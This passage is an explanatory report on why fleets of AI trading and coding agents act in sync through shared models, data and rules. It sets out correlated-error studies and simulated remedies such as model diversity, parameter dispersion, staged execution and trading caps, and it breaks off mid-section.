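# Governing large fleets of AI agents: diversity rules, alarm thresholds and intervention after anomalies

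## What is a fleet of AI agents, and why do its members act together?

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by repeatedly planning, acting through software tools and observing the result. A fleet is a large number of these agents running at the same time for one organisation or on one platform. Companies run agents to trade securities, write software and drive taxis. The agents in a fleet often share a model, a data feed and a set of rules, so they tend to make the same choice at the same time. A choice that is harmless when one agent makes it can cause a lot of harm when a thousand make it together. Fleet governance means preventing such harm, or stopping it once it has started and repairing the damage.

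### Agents, fleets and operators

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) counts a program as an agent only if it runs in a repeated loop, so a program that answers a question and stops is not one. The framework, written for the Australian government, covers agents that run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. One piece of software, the harness, turns the model's text into actions and returns the outcomes to it, and another, the scaffold, supplies tools and memory. Self-driving cars run the same kind of loop on much more specialized software.

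Trading agents are a convenient running example because each of their actions has a recorded price and time. A trading agent reads prices, news and a record of its own past trades, chooses an order, sends it to a market, and reads the result at its next turn. A coding agent edits a program, runs the tests, reads the error messages and edits again. A robotaxi observes and acts continuously as it drives.

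The fullest account of a whole fleet is *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* by Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), whose company ran DX Terminal Pro. For 21 days in February and March 2026, 3,505 user-funded accounts traded twelve memecoins, tokens that people buy mostly as a gamble or a joke, with real cryptocurrency. One model, Qwen3-235B, ran every account. About every five minutes, each agent received a fresh description of the market and had to buy, sell or do nothing. The run involved 7.5 million model calls and about 300,000 actions on the blockchain. A successor fleet, DXAP, has had roughly a hundred agents active at a time since June, most trading pretend money at live prices.

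The operator is the organisation that runs the agents and can change, limit or stop them. A robotaxi company or a bank with its own trading agents is a single operator. On a retail broker's platform, the power is split between the customer, who picks the strategy and can switch the agent off, and the broker, who controls the connection through which every order passes. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by who governs the agents, from a single organisation that governs all of them, through groups of organisations under agreed rules, to open networks that nobody governs as a whole. Only a single governing organisation can act on every agent in the system.

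The operator mostly changes the operating layer, meaning the software around the model: settings, prompts, displayed data, order handling and limits. Barton and colleagues found that in both DX fleets, this layer shaped behaviour more than anything in the strategy text did.

### Shared models, shared inputs, shared rules

A fleet can fall into step for three different reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

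Shared models are the most familiar cause. A language model's mistakes come largely from its training, so every copy shares them. If a model misreads a certain kind of central bank statement, a thousand agents running on it will probably misread the next one. Operators can add some randomness to each answer, as DX Terminal Pro did, but the agents will still tend to make the same mistakes. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, an earlier study by the same Australian group (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), calls this failure "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models prove vulnerable to the same inputs. Finance Magnates' *Finance Firms Keep 87% of AI Use Cases Internal* reports survey data from ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, in which 47% of 344 financial firms paid more to Microsoft than to any other AI supplier. Firms with different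 suppliers may still depend on the same model, since a vendor can resell another company's model through its own cloud. This can make the sharing hard to spot from outside.

Shared inputs can make agents act alike even when they run on entirely different models. The input might be a news feed, or a risk model if every agent cuts its position when the same volatility estimate jumps. In DXAP, it was a list on the trading platform. Agents could trade about a hundred contracts, but the list showed only nine: the top three gainers, the top three losers and the three most traded. Those nine drew 46.5% of new positions, against 8.9% if agents had picked at random. To test whether the listed contracts were simply more attractive, Barton and colleagues compared the third-ranked gainer, the last one listed, with the unlisted fourth. Market conditions for the two were statistically indistinguishable,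 yet agents chose the third 1.75 times as often. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a similar concern among industry members that common dependencies can produce correlated failures even where the underlying models differ.

Shared rules synchronize agents more mechanically. If every agent must sell when a holding falls 5% below its purchase price, agents that bought at about the same price will sell at about the same time, even if they run on different models and have read different things. A rule that every agent checks the market at nine each morning has the same effect. Users don't need to coordinate for this to happen, because people choosing from the same short menu of settings will often choose alike. In DXAP, 70 separate agents combined a momentum strategy (buying what is already rising) with the highest trading frequency on offer. Their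 positions made up about 11% of the total but 62% of the liquidations, in which the exchange force-closes a position because losses have used up its collateral. This shows how a common setting can concentrate risk in agents that belong to different people, although it isn't evidence that their losses happened at the same time.

Real fleets usually combine all of these causes. The agents in DX Terminal Pro shared one model, one prompt design and one set of sliders, so when 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought the same token within an hour, the purchases could not be attributed to any single cause. The agents' portfolios also grew more alike over the three weeks. On Barton and colleagues' scale from 0 (two agents hold no tokens in common) to 1 (they hold the same tokens), the average overlap between pairs rose from 0.304 to 0.473. Even so, 92.9% of trades took place in five-minute windows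 with both buyers and sellers, so a fleet running on a single model need not behave as a single trader.

### How sensible agents do harm together

Reid and colleagues wrote in a 2025 report that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." For example, a thousand agents might each hold $10,000 of shares in the same company, with an order to sell if the price drops 5%. For any one owner, the order is a sensible precaution, and selling $10,000 of shares would barely move the price.

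Bad news now lowers the share price by 5%. Sell orders worth $10 million arrive at once, but buyers will take perhaps $1 million at close to the current price. The remaining $9 million has to sell for less. If that leaves the price down 9%, it triggers other agents set to sell at 8%, and their sales lower the price further. Most of the owners get a worse price than if they had sold gradually. Their rule made sense on the assumption that other holders would not sell at the same moment, which is false in a fleet.

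The same thing can happen outside markets. A robotaxi that stops when it cannot make sense of a junction is being cautious, but fifty stopped at the same junction block the road for an ambulance. Retrying a failed request is standard programming practice, but a thousand coding agents retrying together can keep an overloaded server down. Testing agents one at a time will not reveal these problems, because each agent passes on its own.

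### How many independent agents does a fleet contain?

Statistics offers a way to express the likeness as a headcount. Take N agents, and score each one +1 when it buys and −1 when it sells. Let σ² be the variance of one agent's score, and let ρ be the average correlation between pairs of agents: 0 if they act independently, 1 if they always do the same thing. Adding up the scores gives N variance terms of σ² each and N(N − 1) covariance terms that average ρσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the fleet's average score:

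σ² × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

For n fully independent agents the variance of the average would be σ²/n. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for n gives the effective number of independent agents:

**N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)**

For 1,000 agents and ρ = 0.1, that is 1,000 / 100.9, or about 10. For ρ = 0.5, it is 1,000 / 500.5, or about 2. The right-hand column below gives the standard deviation of the gap between the number of buyers and the number of sellers, for agents that are equally likely to buy or sell.

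| Average correlation ρ | Effective number, out of 1,000 | Typical gap between buyers and sellers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 32 |
| 0.01 | 91 | 105 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 318 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 707 |
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 |

A correlation of only 0.01, which an operator would struggle to notice by looking at a few pairs of agents, already removes nine tenths of the fleet's independence. Adding agents does not restore it, because the effective number of independent agents cannot exceed 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.1, a hundred agents count as about 9, a thousand as 9.9, and a million as just under 10.

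The formula uses an average, so very different fleets can get the same result. A thousand agents that all resemble each other slightly (ρ = 0.1) have an effective number of about 10, and so do ten blocs of a hundred identical agents with no connection between the blocs. An operator would want to treat those two fleets quite differently. The result also depends on which behavior is measured, since agents can agree on direction and differ on timing, or share errors only on one type of task. ρ can also change with conditions. Agents that trade independently on a quiet day may all hit the same trigger on a bad one, so an estimate from quiet days can badly overstate how many independent agents the operator will have on a bad day.

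### How far deployment has gone

Retail brokers have moved fastest. The US broker Robinhood (2026) opened its platform to customers' own agents in May 2026, and by 29 September more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for them. Agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day, though a tool use can be a price lookup rather than a trade. The accounts still hold little money. On its earnings call in late October, the company put their assets at over $250 million, according to a Chinese-language transcript, 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That is roughly $1,700 an account and less than 0.1% of the nearly $400 billion on the platform.

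Robinhood is also putting agents inside its own app, for customers who would never connect one themselves. The headline of Roberts (2026), *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, was premature, since the company's announcement that day described the product as "coming soon". By the October call it was live, at what management called an early stage. Its design could lead agents to act in sync, because customers choose among a few labs' models, one OpenAI model is free until the end of the year, and every agent gets the same market data sources by default. One check on this is that customers approve each trade by hand unless they turn that setting off.

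Other brokers have made similar choices. Anthropic's Claude powers nine in ten of the broker agents that trade live accounts, according to a count in Finance Magnates' *Claude Powers Nine of Ten Broker AI Agents*, and most of the connections use one protocol. None of the launches in that count lets an agent deposit, withdraw or move client money.

Professional trading firms are more cautious. A Greenwich survey of US equity brokers in the second quarter of 2026 found that 6% used AI to select trading strategies and another 35% expected to do so soon. The Full FX's *AI in Markets* reports that the FMSB, a standards body for wholesale markets, said fully autonomous trading systems are "not yet present in financial markets". The DX fleets are a counterexample, so this can only be true of the wholesale markets the FMSB deals with. Across finance more broadly, Private Banker International reports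 that 52% of firms in a Cambridge survey were "experimenting" with agents, while Banking Exchange describes the same 52% as "already using" them. "Experimenting" is the safer description, particularly as Banking Exchange adds that many current applications stay in lower-risk areas. In late November, traders interviewed for *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) still expected to keep their jobs for a while.

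Outside finance, organisations already use agents to write production code. Reid and colleagues note in the 2026 framework that agents do especially well at this because tests expose errors quickly.

Research on trading agents has also grown quickly, but much of it does not extend to live markets. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 185 studies. In 80 of them, an agent issued trades and the researchers scored the outcome in a backtest on past prices, a simulation, a benchmark or live trading. Only 47 of those 80 reported explicit transaction costs.

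### What an operator can change

An anomaly is a burst of fleet behaviour that departs from the normal pattern, such as hundreds of agents selling one asset within minutes. The table lists the measures an operator can take and the stage at which each takes effect.

| Lever | What it acts on | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| Run several different models | Shared models | Before |
| Vary data feeds and displayed lists | Shared inputs | Before |
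| Parameter dispersion: give agents different trigger levels or settings | Shared rules | Before |
| Random delays and staged execution: spread actions over time | Timing | During |
| Hard limits and rate limits: cap actions in software the agent cannot override | Size and number of actions | During |
| Alarms for synchronised behaviour | Detection | During |
| Automatic halts, including circuit breakers and kill switches | All activity by an agent, a fleet or a market | During |
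| Human review | Individual flagged cases | During and after |
| Isolation of faulty agents | Spread of a fault | During and after |
| Staged restart | Return to normal operation | After |

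## Does using several different models make agents' mistakes independent?

Using several different models does not make agents' mistakes independent. Models from different companies share many of their mistakes, and the most capable models tend to share the most. Spreading a fleet over several models can lower the risk that all its agents are wrong at the same time, but by far less than it would if the models' mistakes were independent.

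### What several models would buy

A diversity rule would require an operator to spread its agents over several models. Suppose the fleet uses M models, each running an equal share of the agents, and each model's error has variance σ². If the models err independently, the average error has variance σ²/M, so four models would halve the typical error compared with a single model, and a hundred would cut it to a tenth.

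If the errors of any two models instead have correlation ρ, the earlier variance formula for a fleet of agents applies to models as well. Rearranged, it separates a shared part of the error, with variance ρσ², from a part peculiar to each model, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging shrinks only the peculiar part:

**variance of the average error = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² / M**

The first term is a floor. It does not contain M, so adding models cannot lower it.

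For example, suppose each model estimates a stock's value and is typically off by $10 (a variance of 100). If ρ is 0.4, the error the models share accounts for 40 of that 100, so the typical error of their average can't fall below √40, or about $6.32, however many models are added.

| Number of models | Typical error, independent models | Typical error, ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
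| 2 | $7.07 | $8.37 |
| 4 | $5.00 | $7.42 |
| 10 | $3.16 | $6.78 |
| 100 | $1.00 | $6.37 |

Four models already deliver about 70% of the improvement possible at this correlation. The case for a diversity rule therefore depends heavily on ρ, which researchers have measured in several ways.

### Trading decisions

The measurement closest to a trading fleet comes from *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026), which splits each model's order into two parts. The corrective part depends on the gap between an asset's price and its fundamental value. For example, a model that buys when the price is $100 and the value is $120, and buys more when the gap is wider, is pushing the price towards the value. The rest of the order is "non-corrective" and might be a reaction to a recent price trend or an analyst's opinion.

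Seven models each responded to 64 scenarios, which varied the gap, the recent trend, the volatility and the analysts' views. Ross and colleagues averaged each model's five answers to each scenario, used a regression to remove the part explained by the gap, and correlated what was left for each of the 21 pairs of models. The correlation was higher between more capable models, whether capability was measured by an exam-style benchmark or by ratings from people comparing chatbot answers. It did not differ significantly between pairs from the same provider and pairs from different providers.

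The variance of a single model's non-corrective behaviour was 0.021, and the floor, the variance that remains however many models are combined, was 0.010. That implies a correlation between models (ρ) of about 0.48, so any number of such models would be equivalent to at most about two independent ones.

This figure probably overstates how many mistakes the models share, because non-corrective behaviour isn't necessarily wrong. For example, two models count as correlated if they both sell a little after an analyst's sensible warning. Averaging five answers also removes randomness that would make individual agents less alike. The link with capability is less certain than it would be with 21 independent data points, because these are pairs drawn from only seven models, with each model appearing in six pairs.

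Ross and colleagues also simulated a market for a single asset, whose fundamental value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. They gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random with language-model agents. When the agents had accurate information, their similarity was useful, and the price followed the value more closely as their share of the market grew. The researchers then gave every agent eight comments per round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. In a market made up entirely of agents, the gap between price and value became five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. Depending on the model, only 42% to 68% of the agents' orders pushed the price toward the value, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

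Each simulated market used a single model, so these runs don't show whether a mixture would have done better. Ross and colleagues give a theoretical reason to doubt it. Mixing model families removes the errors specific to one family, but false commentary reaches every agent whatever its model. A shared starting position also affects every agent regardless of model. Their agents began with identical portfolios and hit cash or inventory limits at similar times.

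### The same wrong answers

The broadest comparison is an older paper, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Across 71 models on one multiple-choice leaderboard, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, against 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Later work, including the 2026 framework by Reid and colleagues, often attributes the 60% to all 350 or so models, but it comes from the set of 71.

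A match rate of 60% can't be used directly in the formula above because it isn't a correlation of 0.6. Some wrong options are also more plausible than others, which would produce matches even between unrelated models. Still, Kim and colleagues found that accurate models matched more often than weak ones, even after adjusting for company, architecture and size. One pair of models from Google and Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time.

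### How many votes is a panel worth?

Operators often have several models vote on an answer, or use one model to check another. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it, or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By the formula for the effective number of independent agents, the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise this above about 2.6.

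Using models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors only slightly, from about 0.44 within a family to 0.39 across families. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between two models from different families, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Rewording the prompt or adding randomness had almost no effect, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Ambiguous questions explain some of the correlation, but even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed on the answer, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

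The most worrying result for anyone who treats agreement as a safety check is that the nine models were wrong on 9.1% of the 319 questions on which they all agreed. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling products for online shops, similarly found that 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth only about 2.6 independent votes. Model family mattered more in this study, with a correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. The panel also beat each of its members, whereas Kohli's panel did not. On one set of questions, Kohli's panel scored 77.7% and the best single model scored 84.2%. Voting can therefore be worthwhile, but an operator should compare the panel with its best member before paying for it.

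Even a clear drop in correlation may barely reduce the mistakes that get through. If two models each wrongly accept a share p of false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, they both accept the same false claim with probability

**p² + ρp(1 − p)**

If two models each err with probability p = 0.2 and their errors have correlation ρ = 0.36, the probability that both err is p² + ρp(1 − p), or 9.8%. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces it only to 8.2%, because the p² term remains even when the errors are independent. Making each model more accurate shrinks both terms.

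In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested 15 models with downloadable weights, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity as well as from its text. With one method of reading the internal activity, pairing models from different families cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but lowered the rate of shared false acceptances only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

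Pairwise correlations also don't show how often every model fails at once, which is the case an operator fears most. If three models are each wrong half the time and no two are correlated, all three might never fail together, or they might do so on a quarter of all questions. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems and found 17 (5.2%) that every model got wrong. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. The size of the discrepancy is uncertain because 17 is a small number, but no system that chooses among these models' answers could have solved those problems.

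### The precedent in software

Engineers faced the same problem forty years ago with N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program from one specification, all the versions run together, and a majority vote decides the output. The method works best if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

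Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide whether radar signals justified launching an anti-missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, then ran on a million more. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight failed together. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that if the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 127 times.

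Some programmers made the same mistake in geometry. For instance, when checking whether three points lay on a line, they tested for an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. Shared teaching didn't explain the failures, because programs from different universities also failed on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification either, which an earlier experiment had already helped to debug.

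Supporters of the method objected strongly, especially Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and his former students. They said that the programmers had not followed a proper development process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that their own, more disciplined experiment had found very few identical faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA group had counted faults in the code but never tested whether the programs failed together. Different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They also cited a NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities, in which a team that included one of the critics, John Kelly, had also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

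The reply is convincing on the narrow question of independence. The wider dispute about how much faults overlap continued, and a later paper co-written by another of the critics, Cai, Lyu and Vouk's *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, still called it "debatable". Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, also argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish independence at the extreme levels of reliability life-critical systems need.

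Voting still helped. In the 1986 experiment, a single program failed on average about 700 times in a million, while a team of three failed about 40 times.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the acceptance tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many made the same mistake of using the circle that passes through three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them.

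Having the programs vote in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting one bad program, which caused more than half of all the failures. Voting did not eliminate the shared mistake. Nearly a third of the three-program teams still failed on some inputs, and the worst failed on 419, because a vote cannot correct an error that two of the three members make. This is another form of the variance floor, since combining versions removes errors peculiar to one version but leaves the errors they share.

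*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared programs from twelve models on 224 coding problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all five programs came from one model, voting achieved 24% of the gain expected from independent failures. Changing the model made the most difference, changing the programming language made some, and changing the prompt made almost none. Failures also overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest values a problem allowed, so tests on routine cases are likely to overestimate diversity.

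### What a diversity rule could require

A rule could demand variety at several points, and the evidence for them differs a good deal.

| Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Different providers | Weak. Ross and colleagues found no significant effect. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company matched on wrong answers 2 to 7 percentage points more often. |
| Different base models | Moderate. Sharing an architecture added about 8 points in Kim and colleagues' larger set. |
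| Different prompts | Almost no effect in Kohli's panel or in the code compared by Nogueira and colleagues. |
| Different data | Largely untested. Ross and colleagues showed the harm from shared false commentary, but did not compare it with varied sources. |

Using several providers may still be useful because a faulty update from one affects only the agents on its models. Average correlations don't capture this benefit. In one market simulation, splitting agents equally among ten providers did not reduce market-wide selling, but it did limit the damage from a single faulty provider. A cap on the share of agents that may run on any one model would help limit such damage. For the checking stage, the Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* (2026) suggests using human review and fixed rules alongside models. There is less reason to expect their mistakes to match a language model's.

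The simplest way to check compliance is to list which provider and base model each agent uses. This is easy to audit, but models with different labels can behave alike. A better test is to run every model in the fleet on the same questions and measure how often they fail on the same ones. Kohli's estimates stabilized after about 200 questions, and Chen's reported experiments cost about $270 in model fees. Cost should therefore not deter a company with a large fleet, though finding realistic questions with known answers is harder.

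Kohli recommends caution when the number of effective votes is less than half the number of models. If this were a legal threshold, an operator could sometimes comply by dropping a model. At a correlation of 0.39, three models would meet the threshold and four would not, although four provide slightly more effective votes. Requiring a minimum number of effective votes would avoid this problem, especially alongside a limit on how often all the models fail at once.

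Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial test for shared mistakes when nobody knows the right answers. Each model is asked whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether it is larger. A model that answers yes to both has made a mistake, and two models that do so on the same pair of claims share a mistake. The test misses models that are consistently wrong, so finding few shared mistakes does not prove that the models are diverse. Trading decisions often have no single right answer. For these, an operator could use the method of Ross and colleagues, which removes the reaction to price gaps from each model's orders and correlates what remains across models.

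The main drawback of a diversity rule is lower accuracy. If one model is clearly the best, every agent moved to another model performs worse on its own. In a simulated job market, Kim and colleagues found that employers collectively hired the best applicants when each used a recent model from a different company. Choosing models at random gave more variety but worse hires. Among the markets that relied on language models, hires were worst when every employer used the same randomly chosen model. This supports using several strong models rather than adding weak ones for variety. The Gradient Institute also expects diversity to reduce consistency and efficiency somewhat. Customers with identical instructions might get different results, and each extra model needs its own testing and maintenance.

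Reid and colleagues recommend a mild version of such a rule, in which organisations audit which agents share a base model, training data or prompts, and consider diversifying. The advice is not binding, and its publication does not commit the Australian government to act. They also call mixing models a limited barrier, because a false belief still spread in the AI Village, a public experiment with agents from several companies. Ross and colleagues want regulators to audit correlations across whole populations of models, as financial supervisors already monitor risks shared by many banks. New York City requires companies to audit their hiring algorithms, but Kim and colleagues say researchers have done little to study the extent to which different employers' systems reject the same people.

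## Does varying agents' rules and timing work better than varying their models?

Varying agents' rules and timing works better in simulations, at least when the danger is that all the agents sell at once. In one detailed simulation, giving agents different trigger levels roughly halved the worst market-wide selling, while spreading them over ten model providers made no measurable difference. Model diversity did limit the damage when a single provider's model went wrong. However, the simulated agents all follow fixed formulas rather than running on language models.

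### A simulated market for AI advisers

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulated a market in which AI agents manage the savings of thousands of clients, who can hold 20 large US stocks and cash. The simulation draws the stocks' underlying price moves from real daily returns between 1990 and 2022, resampled in blocks averaging 20 days to keep calm and turbulent spells intact. The agents' own trading then moves prices further. At the standard settings, the agents manage 5% of the market.

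Each agent works in four steps:

1. It forms an opinion of each stock. Part of the opinion is common to all models, part is peculiar to the provider's model, and part reflects the client's circumstances. Recent price rises also make the agent more optimistic. Kohli set the common part from the correlation that Ross and colleagues measured between real models.
2. It chooses a target portfolio. Each client normally keeps between 30% and 90% of their money in stocks, and the agent tilts that portfolio slightly towards the stocks it prefers. It updates the tilt only when the client talks to it, which clients do more often after large market moves.
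3. It runs a risk check every day, whether or not the client has been in touch.
4. It trades. If a holding is more than half a percentage point away from its target, the agent closes the gap the same day.

The risk check applies two kinds of rule. Half of the agents have a volatility target, which limits how much the client's portfolio should swing in value. A client with 60% in stocks has a target of 12% a year, so if estimated volatility doubles from 12% to 24%, the agent halves the client's stock holdings. All the agents estimate volatility with the same formula from the same prices, so they tend to cut on the same days. In addition, 30% of agents have a rule based on drawdown, the portfolio's fall from its highest value. When drawdown passes 15%, the agent sells half the client's stocks, and it buys them back once drawdown has shrunk to 7.5%.

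Trades move prices by a square-root law that researchers have found in real markets:

**price impact = daily volatility × √(outstanding orders / normal daily volume)**

If a stock has a daily volatility of 2%, selling a quarter of a normal day's volume lowers its price by 1%, and selling a full day's volume lowers it by 2%. The market absorbs 5% of the outstanding orders each day, so the price gradually recovers. Price impact grows with volatility, and the agents' selling raises volatility, so one wave of sales can make the next more damaging.

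### Measuring the damage

For every five-day period, the simulation records how far the agents' own trading moved the average stock price. Kohli's main measure, "synchronized liquidation at risk" (here, "tail loss"), is the smallest fall among the worst 1% of those periods. A tail loss of 150 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) means that in one five-day period out of a hundred, the agents push the market at least 1.5% below where it would have been without them.

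Tail loss rose from 62 basis points when agents managed 1% of the market to 141 at 5% and 216 at 15%. Ordinary volatility rose only from 19.5% a year without agents to 19.7% when they managed 15% of the market, so a supervisor who watched only volatility would miss the increase in tail loss.

Kohli also compared the agents with a conventional robo-adviser, which held identical opinions but reviewed each client only every 21 trading days, on a staggered schedule. The always-on agents produced between 1.47 and 1.90 times as much tail loss, depending on their share of the market. This suggests timing matters a lot, although the robo-adviser also tolerated larger gaps between actual and target holdings and did not react to clients' attention. The size of the effect is also uncertain, since the ratio at a 5% share was 1.82 with a margin of error of 0.79.

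### What each measure achieved

Kohli then tested several remedies, running each on the same price histories, clients and opinions as the market without it. Using the same inputs matters because tail loss varies a lot between runs. At the standard settings, it averaged 141 basis points in one set of runs and 195 in another.

The table gives 95% intervals in brackets. Client welfare is the average return after trading costs, minus a penalty for risk.

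| Measure | Change in tail loss | Change in client welfare (basis points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Three equal providers | +2% (±5) | +4 (±15) |
| Ten equal providers | +0% (±5) | +3 (±22) |
| Opinions depend more on the client | +6% (±3) | +41 (±13) |
| Random noise in opinions, low | 0% (±3) | −38 (±18) |
| Random noise in opinions, high | +12% (±4) | −226 (±26) |
| Execution over five days | −24% (±6) | +40 (±13) |
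| Execution over ten days | −36% (±10) | +54 (±53) |
| Parameter dispersion, half strength | −43% (±17) | −16 (±69) |
| Parameter dispersion, full strength | −52% (±6) | −2 (±28) |
| Trading cap, loose | −27% (±9) | −3 (±27) |
| Trading cap, middle setting | −35% (±4) | 0 (±21) |
| Trading cap, tight | −59% (±8) | +58 (±112) |
| Five-day execution, full dispersion and middle cap | −63% (±4) | +36 (±34) |

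Parameter dispersion was the strongest single measure that did not interfere with everyday trading. It gave agents different volatility targets, drawdown thresholds and lookback periods for estimating volatility. Every client still had a risk limit, but the limits no longer took effect at the same time.

Adding random noise to the agents' opinions did much worse than varying their rules and timing. The agents traded on each random change, so at the highest setting they replaced the equivalent of the whole portfolio about eleven times a year, compared with once normally. The clients paid for those trades, and the rules that caused the market-wide selling were still in place.

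The trading cap takes effect only when the agents' combined orders grow unusually large. At the middle setting, orders above 20% of normal daily volume trigger it, and it then limits them to 10%. The tight version cut tail loss by more than parameter dispersion did, but it was active on 54% of days, so it was more like a permanent restriction on trading than an emergency measure. The middle version was active on 15% of days by itself, but on only 0.7% when Kohli combined it with staged execution and parameter dispersion, because the agents had stopped selling together and their combined orders rarely grew large enough to trigger it.

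Together, the three measures cut tail loss by 63%. They would have cut it by about 76% if each had removed its usual percentage of what the others left, so their effects overlap. An operator who can make only one change would get most of the benefit from parameter dispersion. Adding ten equal providers and more personal opinions to the combination did not improve the result, with the reduction at 62%.

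The combination caused no measurable loss to clients as a group. The gain of 36 basis points is less certain, because in further tests with different assumptions the effect ranged from a loss of 103 basis points to a gain of 273, and none of those estimates was distinguishable from zero. The welfare figure is also a wealth-weighted average across clients. Under parameter dispersion, two people with the same risk tolerance can have different triggers, and the average doesn't show whether the one who sells later ends up worse off. A platform would have to explain that difference to its customers.

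### Why shared rules do more harm than shared opinions

Suppose every agent prefers one stock to another. They sell the second to buy the first, so one price rises, the other falls, and the market as a whole barely moves. But when a volatility target takes effect, the agent sells some of each holding and keeps the cash.

Kohli tested this by letting agents act much more strongly on their opinions. A typical large five-day distortion in relative stock prices grew from 327 to 445 basis points, while market-wide tail loss stayed about the same, at 195 before and 186 after. Shared opinions therefore caused agents to crowd into and out of particular stocks.

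The simulation also has a less obvious effect, in which crowding can soften a market-wide sale. Take two stocks, each with a daily volatility of 2%, and let agents sell a tenth of a normal day's volume of both. Under the square-root law, each price falls by about 0.63%. Now suppose that a shared opinion had already left unabsorbed purchases of the first stock, worth a quarter of a day's volume, and equal sales of the second. The same market-wide sale cancels part of the purchases in the first stock and adds to the existing sales in the second. Under the square-root law, an order moves the price most when no other orders are outstanding, so the sale now has a smaller effect on both stocks. Their prices fall by an average of only about 0.20%:

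| | Outstanding orders before → after | Price effect before → after |
|---|---|---|
| First stock | +0.25 → +0.15 of a day's volume | +1.00% → +0.77% |
| Second stock | −0.25 → −0.35 of a day's volume | −1.00% → −1.18% |
| Average | 0 → −0.10 | 0 → −0.20% |

This could explain why making opinions more personal slightly increased tail loss. To test this, Kohli replaced the square-root law with one in which impact grows in proportion to orders, which removes the cushioning. The link between concentration and lower tail loss weakened, but the margins of error on the two estimates overlap heavily, so the test offers only modest support for the explanation.

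The variance floor described earlier also limits the benefit of adding providers. If one provider serves about 80% of agents, as StatCounter's figures for consumer chatbots suggest, the agents' opinions in the model are equivalent to those of about 2.0 independent investors. Spreading the agents equally over an unlimited number of providers would raise that only to 3.5.

Kohli recommends model diversity where the concern is crowding in individual stocks, but the paper's results give this little support. Using ten equal providers reduced the distortion between stocks by 1% (±3) at the standard settings and by 5% (±3) when agents acted strongly on their opinions. Making opinions more personal reduced it by 10% and 15% in the same two cases. Combining staged execution, dispersion and a trading cap reduced it by 24% at the standard settings.

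### Which measure suits which rule

A simple calculation suggests that staged execution should trigger far fewer volatility targets but just as many drawdown rules. Suppose a large sale lowers prices by 5%. Volatility formulas square daily price moves, so a 5% fall in one day counts as 25, while the same sale spread over five days, at 1% a day, counts as 5 in total. Drawdown rules respond to the total loss, which is 5% either way.

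Kohli tested the prediction in markets where the agents managed 10% of all stocks and every agent followed the same type of rule. The results came out the other way round:

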